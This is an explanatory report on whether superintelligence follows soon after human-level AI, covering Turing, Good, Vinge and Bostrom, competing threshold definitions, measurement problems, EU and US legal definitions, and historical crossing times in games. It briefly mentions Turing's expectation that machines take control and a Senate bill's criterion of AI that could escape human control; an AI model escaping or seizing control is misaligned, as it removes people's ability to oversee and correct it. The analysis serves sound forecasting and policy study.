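# From artificial general intelligence to superintelligence: the threshold, the speed of the transition, and what it could do to privacy and democracy

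## The claim, its origins and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Writers usually discuss it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. A common claim is that machines will soon surpass the best experts once they match people in general ability, and that society enters the age of superintelligence when computers outperform the smartest humans.

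An AI researcher gave a popular version of the claim in 2025 in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Once computers match human intelligence, he wrote, "it would be conceited to think they wouldn't surpass it", because human intelligence is an accident of evolution and engineers have often outdone nature, as aeroplanes outfly birds. This is a reason to expect machines to surpass humans eventually, but it gives no reason to expect this soon, and it leaves open which humans the machines would have to surpass.

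The full claim contains three statements:

1. **The line.** Superintelligence begins where AI outperforms the most capable individual humans across almost all cognitive work (the smartest-human threshold).
2. **The speed.** AI that has reached general human level crosses that line soon afterwards.
3. **The society.** Life changes at the crossing, rather than long before it or long after.

Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. If machines took forty years to get from the level of a typical person to that of the best experts, the threshold would still exist, but the claim about speed would be false. Machines could also cross the threshold within months, while hospitals, courts and firms took decades to reorganise around them. Or the largest changes might come before the threshold, from cheap machines of ordinary ability doing most office work.

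The other two statements depend on the one about the line, because they refer to it. If a system beats the best mathematicians but fails at tasks an average clerk can do, it has crossed the line in one field and not in another. There would then be no single date for "at the crossing" or from which to measure "soon", so both statements would need to be reworded for each field.

### Basic terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, and often does it better than any person. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers use AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, and they offer short definitions to separate them. They define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. This is a higher bar than matching the typical person, and the difference matters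 a good deal for the statement about speed. If "a human" includes the best physicist and the best novelist, an AGI already equals the top performers in every field and is only a small step from the smartest-human threshold, which makes "soon" close to true by definition. If the bar is the typical person, an AGI still has to cross the whole human range, the span between average and best.

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers *train* it by feeding it text and other data and rewarding successful answers, while a procedure adjusts the numbers to improve its performance. This typically takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. *Running* the trained model means computing its output for a given input. Each running copy is called an *instance*, and a company with enough chips can run a great many at once. So "AI outperforms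 the smartest humans" can refer to one instance against one person, or to all the instances a company can run.

*Effective compute* is a measure of what goes into training. It multiplies computing power by the gains from more efficient algorithms:

effective compute = physical computing power × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory triples its computing power, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. Forecasters can use this measure to put better chips, bigger budgets and better methods on one scale. It measures inputs, not how much ability a sixfold increase would add.

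As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous open conjectures. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane still classed generative AI as narrow in 2025. That label now fits badly, though the same system can still be superhuman at some tasks and below average at others. Some company leaders say the transition is already under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described a continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, so he was asserting the social change without a threshold.

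### Turing and Good

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, described how intelligent machines might learn and improve. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his conclusion that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

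Turing compared machines with "our" powers and did not mention geniuses or institutions. He expected machines to outstrip those powers quickly but did not say how quickly. He expected them to take control "at some stage", which could be a good while later.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the remark into something closer to an argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times that expense, one could probably build one with that of a baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce the equal of a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

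In a note, Good considered why people are not cleverer than they are. Very large brains might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, but he preferred other explanations. The human head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, and neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise. If so, the body limits human genius, and a machine in a large room does not share that limit. This argument removes one reason to expect a barrier just above human level, but it is thin because it includes no measurement of how ability grows with size.

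The better-known paper, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came three years later. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with individuals rather than organisations. The machine would have to beat the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry, which even the smartest person could not do.

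Good was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because the usual method of constructing human brains is easier. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that it could be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. In 1962 he had put the extra cost at only a small percentage, and he showed no calculation for either figure. Both figures are about money, and doubling a budget may take a week or ten years, so estimating the time also requires a spending rate.

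Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to lead to an "intelligence explosion", his name for machines designing ever better machines, which would "transform society in an unimaginable way". In the earlier essay he made more specific predictions: giant monthly advances in medicine, overpopulation as disease disappeared, unemployment, and human scientists becoming less important. In both texts, the upheaval comes more from what the machines do next than from their surpassing the cleverest person.

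His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. These errors count against his forecast of when human-level AI would come, but they are only weak evidence about how long the step from there to superintelligence takes, because there was no human-level machine from which to measure it.

### Vinge's singularity

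Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the social change more closely to superhuman intelligence than anyone before him. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a break in human history brought on by accelerating technology. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, society would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

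His comparison, "greater than human intelligence", was looser than Good's because he did not specify which humans or how many. It covered computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, people working through very close interfaces with machines, and biologically improved brains. He addressed speed in one sentence, writing that if researchers can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

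Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity, and any test of the claim has to account for the difference. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A fast mind of ordinary quality could beat every expert on any task with a deadline without having any idea beyond an ordinary person's reach, so whether it has surpassed the smartest humans depends on how much time the humans are given.

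Two of his remarks are hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold. He expected symptoms before the singularity, including automation of higher and higher-level jobs and "true" technological unemployment, so much of the social change would come before the threshold. He also said that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, a person with a computer could outperform the best unaided people on written tests in 1993, yet this did not start a new era.

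### Bostrom's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its present vocabulary. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. One of its section titles, "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence", is almost word for word the claim about speed.

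He gave several reasons. AIs would help to build better AIs. Funding would jump once machines reached human level, because each further improvement would be worth much more. One AI's skills might be copied directly into another, without repeating the training. Faster hardware would also help, even if software did not improve. With processor speed doubling every 18 months, a human-level AI would think twice as fast after the first doubling, and after a few more would be what he called a weak superintelligence.

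The hardware argument is the easiest to check, but it supports less than the title of Bostrom's section claims. If speed doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold speed-up takes ten doublings, or fifteen years. Bostrom describes the result as an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain, only much faster. It is doubtful that this meets his definition of superintelligence as something much smarter than the best human brains, so the claim has to rest on his other reasons. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom clarified that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent.

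Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide public. His best-known definition of superintelligence, which Fitch quoted to him in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, is any mind that far outdoes "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best people or everyone together. Another of his definitions, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a sceptical lecture, is narrower because it compares superintelligence with "the best current human minds". Wilks notes that Bostrom admitted the definition was vague, and that it has to cover many domains because computers have long beaten people at single ones, from arithmetic to chess.

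The book is more cautious about speed than the 1998 title. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes three possible speeds for the takeoff, the passage from human level to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but said he could not exclude a slow one. The guide reconstructs his argument step by step and finds it unconvincing. Bostrom had also suggested that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by quickly reading the whole internet. One commenter asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of it. That objection has held up, because today's language models have already learned from vast amounts of internet text and can no longer make that particular leap.

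The same chapter has a curve on which machine intelligence passes human level and later the level of all human civilisation combined. The definitions disagree mainly about the distance between those two levels. The researcher in Information Age holds that superintelligence already exists in human groups, because people collectively know how to build a nuclear power station although no one person does. Bostrom had ruled this out in 1998. He argued that companies and the scientific community are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

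That is fair enough as a point about the word "intellect", but for what a machine could do in the world, the more relevant comparison is often with a group of people. According to Bostrom's own paper, producing a new chip took about 400 engineers at the time. A machine that was better than the best of them could still have been far worse than all 400 together at designing its successor's hardware, unless it ran in enough copies to form a team.

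## Where the line could be drawn, and how anyone would know it was crossed

To test whether a machine has crossed the smartest-human threshold, testers must first decide whom it has to beat, on how many kinds of task, and with what tools and how much time on each side. Researchers have published several candidate thresholds, which differ so much on these points that a system could be well past one and far short of another.

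### From the median person to the large organisation

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, all of Google DeepMind, rate AI systems by their rank among people. An *Emerging* system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Four levels lie above it:

- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
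- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than every human.

"Levels of AGI" applies its performance levels separately to narrow systems and to general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It classes AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. A general system at the top level is what the paper calls artificial superintelligence. As of September 2023, it rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall, but Competent at short essays and simple coding.

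The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent in English. This makes even the Competent level fairly demanding. In programming, a system has to match the median programmer, who programs for a living, rather than the median adult, who cannot program. A percentile also doesn't show how much better or worse a system is than the people it is ranked against. If a million people practise a skill, as many as ten thousand of them may be better than a system at the 99th percentile, and the best of them may be slightly better or far better.

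In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined the line by intelligence itself. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI+ looks like the purest form of the smartest-human threshold, but it differs from the Superhuman level. Chalmers compares the machine with the most intelligent person alive, who would lose to specialists in most fields, while Morris and colleagues, like Good, compare it with the best specialist in each field. Chalmers also stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so Vinge's weak superhumanity, an ordinary mind running very fast, would not be AI+.

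AI++ has another problem, because "as far beyond" only makes sense on a scale where distances mean something. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for superintelligence works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. He therefore uses only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has the same problem with growth, because an AI's abilities could rise exponentially on one fairly natural scale and linearly on another.

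The highest candidate line also comes from DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less.

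Suppose the group has 30,000 members who put 300,000 person-years into the problem over ten years, and the machine has at most one year to do better. The most gifted individual, working alone for a fifty-year career, can put in only fifty. A machine could therefore beat every individual at everything and still fall far short of this standard.

So the smartest-human threshold falls between DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues nearly say this when they remark that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence and would lie between the two. They don't divide that range any further. They set the bar for ASI so high partly to avoid having to decide whether a million running copies of a model are one system or many, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. The choice of threshold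 affects any claim about speed, because AI might surpass the best individual soon after AGI but take longer to surpass the 30,000 experts. Readers of a forecast about "superintelligence" therefore need to know which threshold the forecaster meant.

### A scale without a natural step

Genewein and colleagues defend their loose definitions by pointing to a formal measure of intelligence on which no sharp cut-off exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin from an informal definition: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An *environment* is anything that responds to those actions and pays out a reward, such as a game, a puzzle or a market. The score of an agent π is

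Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion.

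The weighting follows Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, though Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent scores higher on their measure if it does well when the simple pattern is the true one.

The measure also favors breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets nearly the full reward in the chess environment and almost none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter work out that it would score below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program gets some reward in a huge number of simple environments.

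The formula doesn't refer to people. An agent that improves slightly in one environment gains slightly in score, and the total can rise by tiny amounts up to a theoretical maximum. An average person and the best physicist would each have a score, but the scale has no break at either point. If that is the right picture of intelligence, "the age of superintelligence" is a label for a range of scores, and somebody has to choose where that range starts.

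No one can use the measure to find out where today's systems stand, because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The list of environments is also infinite. Testers could approximate the score by trying an agent on a sample of short programs, but the result would depend on the sample.

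A more serious problem is that the scores depend heavily on the choice of programming language. A program's length varies with the language it is written in, so the measure needs a reference language, or more exactly a reference machine. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters, because a translator program of fixed length converts one language into another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable way of behaving, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives very high weight to a world that mimics an ordinary one until the agent departs from the chosen behaviour, and then gives no further reward. Hutter is one of the measure's two inventors, and he and Leike write that its scores are "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference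 machine.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments need descriptions longer than 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 bits or fewer. Running a hospital or a physics laboratory presumably needs a longer description. The score might therefore barely distinguish an ordinary person from a Nobel laureate, although the smartest-human threshold depends on that difference. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the measure literally. The measure supports their claim that intelligence need not come in steps, but it cannot be used to determine how far apart AGI and ASI are.

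### Three imaginary systems

The practical differences between the lines show up best with examples. Suppose that all cognitive work falls into ten equally important fields, and that three systems exist:

- The *lopsided system* beats every human in nine fields but is at the 10th percentile of skilled adults in the tenth.
- The *even system* is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in all ten fields.
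- The *fleet* is a million copies of the even system, each running at human speed.

| Line | Lopsided system | Even system | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's AGI: median human on most tasks | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Expert level: 90th percentile of skilled adults | Passes if nine fields in ten are enough | Passes | Passes |
| Superhuman level: better than every human | Passes if nine fields in ten are enough | Fails | Depends on teamwork |
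| AI+: more intelligent than the most intelligent human | Depends on how the fields count | Depends on how the fields count | Depends on whether a team is one mind |
| DeepMind's ASI: better and faster than tens of thousands of experts | Fails | Fails | Depends on teamwork and on the problem |

The lopsided system's level depends on what percentage of tasks a system must pass, which Morris and colleagues chose not to specify. They expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent, because people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. They mention 90 per cent only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to adopt. The lopsided system would be a superintelligence under that rule but not under a 95 per cent rule. Morris and colleagues also write that people can show a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that humans can typically do and the system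 cannot. If the tenth field were something as ordinary as keeping track of a conversation over several weeks, a strict reader could deny the lopsided system even the Competent level.

The even system loses to a tenth of the practitioners in every field, so it fails any test that compares it with the best in each. But it may have no human equal as an all-rounder. If people's standing in the ten fields were unrelated, the chance of being in the top tenth of all ten would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, which implies fewer than one such person on Earth. Abilities tend to go together, so the real chance is higher, but the system is being compared with trained practitioners, and nobody has time to train for ten professions. Under Chalmers's definition of AI+, whether the system is more intelligent than the most intelligent human depends on the choice of measure.

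The fleet's million copies do a million years' worth of work in one year, more than three times the expert group's 300,000 person-years. The fleet should therefore pass on a problem that divides neatly, such as checking millions of lines of software for errors. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, and the experts needed the full ten years to work through them, copies that think at human speed cannot finish in one. A million good mathematicians may also miss an idea that the best mathematician would have found. Genewein and colleagues account for this in the DeepMind bar by defining the human side as the best that people could achieve by any arrangement, whether an optimally sized group or one outstanding individual.

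### Can uneven abilities have a threshold?

A line is hard to draw for a system that is much better at some tasks than others, and real systems resemble this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an objection that some researchers raise on these grounds. If a system can write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, and if such uneven profiles persist, then forecasters have no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine performance across fields. On this view, the question of when machines will pass the smartest human has no clear answer.

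Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held that human intelligence is specialised, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees. It argues that evolution gave people a collection of specialised abilities, so there is no reason why the best machines should have the same mix or be measured against people. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including ones outside the human repertoire. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the word "human" in "human-level" because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. It adds that no one has settled which tasks count, how to combine abilities, or what resources people and machines may each use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power, meaning the ability to change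 one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people owe most of their power to technology rather than to their brains.

Psychologists can summarise a person's mental abilities in one number, with some success, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Chalmers relies on a single measure in the first version of his argument, but grants that such correlations may not hold in machines. Chess programs are an old example, since being good at chess never meant that they could hold a conversation.

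A threshold can still be meaningful when a system's abilities are uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that a definition requiring expert level at *all* tasks stays coherent however uneven the system is. Under that definition, a system crosses the line when its weakest ability reaches expert level. Chalmers later rebuilds his argument from particular capacities, such as programming, without using general intelligence. Shanahan (2012), who borrows the term AI+, deliberately relies less on any scale of intelligence.

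Breadth can also be counted. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) measures generality as the share of task families in which a system's average result reaches the pass mark set for that family. This avoids deciding how much skill at poetry makes up for a weakness in geometry. But someone still has to set the pass marks, and that choice can change which of two systems ranks higher. If the mark is "better than every human", the lopsided system passes in nine fields and the even system in none. If the mark is the 90th percentile, the lopsided system still passes in nine, but the even system passes in ten.

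Averaging has the same weakness. If each percentile is treated as a score between 0 and 1, the lopsided system has nine scores of 1 and one of 0.1, while the even system has ten scores of 0.9. The ordinary average puts the lopsided system ahead, by 0.91 to 0.90. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is lowered more by the weak field and puts the lopsided system behind, at 0.79 to 0.90. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean for his overall index, for the good reason that it discourages developers from building systems that excel on one axis and fail on another. That choice depends on what people want from AI, and other purposes would justify other averages. For someone worried that an AI could design weapons, for example, a low score in poetry would offer little reassurance.

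*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) offers a definition that uses neither averages nor pass marks. Its central condition is that a superhuman system outperforms a human player in at least one game and is never outperformed in any. The test is clear but severe. If the human player is always the best in the field, neither the lopsided system nor the even one passes. The list of games also has to be limited. Leike and Hutter proved that across every environment a computer could simulate, no way of behaving is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any machine and any person, there is therefore some contrived environment in which the person's way of behaving works better.

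The objection therefore works against a single date, but not against a weaker form of the threshold. One can track the share of the fields people care about in which a machine beats the best human. That share may reach 50, 90 and 100 per cent in quick succession or decades apart. If the milestones are decades apart, "when computers outperform the smartest humans" describes an era.

### Which humans, and with what tools?

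People get better at tasks as their tools and education improve, so a line drawn at human performance moves. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues note, a human side allowed to use any technology it can invent could build an ASI and use it to win, so they limit the human side to ten years and 2010 technology. Chalmers fixes the human baseline at the standards of his own day and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems, so that improved humans do not raise the line.

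A frozen baseline gives a stable answer, but the comparison may no longer matter to anyone. Morris and colleagues give the example of driving, where a self-driving car's safety should be compared with that of a human driver who has modern safety aids, because that is how people would otherwise be driving. The same holds for law and medicine, where the practical alternative to an AI working alone is increasingly a professional who uses one.

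Letting the baseline move causes a different problem, because a person with access to the best AI can always match it by passing on its answers, so the AI alone can never win by much. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that allows for this, under which a system would be an ASI if a large group of people working with it did no better than the system alone. They reject it because it would set the bar even higher, perhaps much higher, and because it could wrongly suggest that people are irrelevant, when somebody still has to decide which results are worth having.

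Even with the tools settled, testers need real people to compare with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its reference and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, with 100 meaning AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. These are sensible ways to find the typical person but nearly useless for finding the smartest one. A random sample of 1,000 adults from a population of five billion has a one-in-five-million chance of including the best person at a given task, so the top score in the sample is a poor guide to the top score in the world. To test the upper line, testers would have to recruit the leading people in every field separately, and keep recruiting as new ones emerged.

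### Testing for ability above the human range

If a laboratory announced a system that beats the best humans at nearly everything, testers could refute the claim by finding a handful of ordinary tasks that the system cannot do. Confirming it would be much harder because, as Morris and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the tasks a general intelligence could do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, but they declined to propose one themselves because the job is so complex. They accept that a system that passes could still fail some test nobody has tried, though they think the remaining failures would at some point be too specialised to matter.

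If a system beats the best human on 1,000 tasks in a row, and testers drew those tasks at random from all the tasks that matter, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would lose on fewer than three in a thousand. That confidence depends on the random draw, but test designers pick tasks that are short, cheap to run and easy to mark, and these may be the tasks at which machines are strongest. Success on them is little evidence of how a system would perform in a ten-year research programme or a negotiation between governments.

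Marking is the next obstacle. An ordinary examination has an answer key that people wrote, and once a system gets everything right, the score cannot rise further. It then fails to separate a system slightly better than the examiners from one vastly better. Harder questions help only if somebody can recognise the right answers, and how far this is possible varies by field:

- In chess, the machine can simply play the champion, and a win is a win.
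- In mathematics, a computer program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, among the recent AI results that exist in this form. A checker needs no talent for finding proofs.
- In weather forecasting or protein structure, nature eventually supplies the answer, though somebody has to wait or run an experiment.
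- In legal strategy, statecraft or literary judgement, the marker is usually another expert, who may mistake a better answer for a worse one.

So superhuman ability can be certified where checking is easier than doing, but certification is doubtful elsewhere. Those other tasks include much of what people have in mind when they worry about machines that outthink them. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges this difficulty in its definition, which requires human experts to judge the machine's strategy to be no worse than average. It notes that even in chess, people did not always accept that the top programs were superhuman.

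How testers treat errors can matter as much as the tasks. An image generator, for example, could be placed at any of four adjacent levels. Morris and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was Expert, because it drew better than most people but produced hands with the wrong number of fingers. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, notes that such a generator might be rated Virtuoso on one benchmark, since 99 per cent of people could not make its pictures, and Emerging on another, since it makes mistakes no person would. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to word their requests.

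DeepMind's line cannot be tested directly. No one will assemble 30,000 experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years for each comparison, which would cost $30 billion in wages at $100,000 a year per person. Past research could provide a rough substitute. If a large field worked on a problem through the 2010s without success, and a machine solved it within a year, the machine would have roughly met the bar on that problem. A collection of such cases could be persuasive for particular sciences, but it would include only problems that had attracted a large field, and it could not cover "virtually all" human activity.

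### Lines in law

Legislators need a line that a court can apply, and most of the lines they have drawn don't compare AI with the smartest human. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and does not use superintelligence as a legal category. Whether a model belongs to this class depends on whether it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced AI models, so the standard changes as those models do. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

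Training compute is useful for drawing the line because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. But it becomes a less reliable measure of ability as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms make training roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with about a ninth of the computation, and the new model would fall below the line despite having the same abilities. Training compute also leaves out the computing power that a finished model uses to work on a problem and the number of copies that will run.

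A US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, defines artificial superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI systems, which it identifies by training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The conditions are that it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended settings, that it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and that it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

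The bill's cognitive condition sets a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. "Match" is weaker than "exceed", "most" is weaker than "virtually all", and the text does not specify which humans a system must match. The even system and the lopsided one would both satisfy the condition, although neither comes near DeepMind's ASI. In this report's terms, the bill describes an autonomous AGI that might escape human control. That may well be the right target for a safety law, since a system need not be cleverer than every expert to do serious harm. But a government could find that a system met the bill's definition of superintelligence years before or after a laboratory announced one that met DeepMind's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the same month, does not use the word and instead uses the figure of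 10^26 operations to identify the models it covers.

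## How quickly machines pass from average to best human performance

One reason machines may pass quickly from average to best human performance is that human brains are all much alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people only deal with other people. He drew a longer scale that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee. On it, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side near the low end, and the scale continues far above them. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he described any genetic differences between them as "engine tweaks".

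Yudkowsky's scale shows the distances between minds but doesn't show how fast AI will cross them. The argument about speed also assumes that if two brains differ little in design, engineers need little extra work to get from one to the other. On that assumption, a machine that had taken decades to reach the village idiot's level would pass Einstein soon afterwards.

AI Impacts, a research group that uses historical data to study how AI might develop, rejects the premise that the step from average to best human performance must be easy to engineer because human brains are so alike. Its *Making or breaking a thinking machine* uses the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The fast cars may have the same design as the slow ones but fewer manufacturing faults. An engineer whose own car is slower than all of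 them learns little from their similarity about how hard it will be to match the fastest. In people, the manufacturing faults would be harmful mutations, which arise in every generation. *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, gives an extreme example. A brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that it is easy to engineer the step from one to the other.

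The same reasoning weakens the evidence that the range is wide. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that the median practitioner of many skills is closer to a beginner than to the best. By contrast, the psychologist David Wechsler argued in 1935 that, on abilities with a natural unit such as running speed, the best of a thousand people usually outperform the worst by a factor of only two or three. None of these ratios can be converted into years of engineering, so estimating those years requires looking at how long machines took to cross the range.

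### Crossing times in games and images

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to cross the range of human performance on several tasks. It usually measures from the level of a beginner rather than an average player, so its figures somewhat overstate the time from average to best.

| Task | Period | Years | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | About 49 | Beginner (Elo 800) | Highest human rating (Elo 2882) |
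| Go | Before 1987–2017 | More than 30 | Beginner (30 kyu) | Top-ranked professional |
| Draughts | About 1956–1994 | About 38 | Beginner | World champion |
| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | About 21 | Someone who has just learnt the game | A strong professional |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012–2015 | 3 | Untrained person (81% correct) | Practised person (94.9% correct) |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996–2016 | 20 | Just below the average specialist | Slightly above the average specialist |

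Chess has the best data. Players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the start of the crossing in 1957, when a program seems to have played at about 800, though the book that gives this figure cites no source for it. The study puts the end in 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov because one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

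These ratings allow a rough test of whether machines pass quickly through the human range. Chess programs gained about 2,100 points in those 49 years, or 43 a year. Between 2006 and July 2020 the top machine rating rose by another 656 points, or 47 a year. So the programs were improving about as fast when they passed the world champion as when they passed club players. At 43 points a year, the climb from an average player, at 1500, to the human record takes 32 years. Machine and human ratings come from different pools of games, so the comparison is loose, but no plausible correction would reduce the climb from three decades to a few months.

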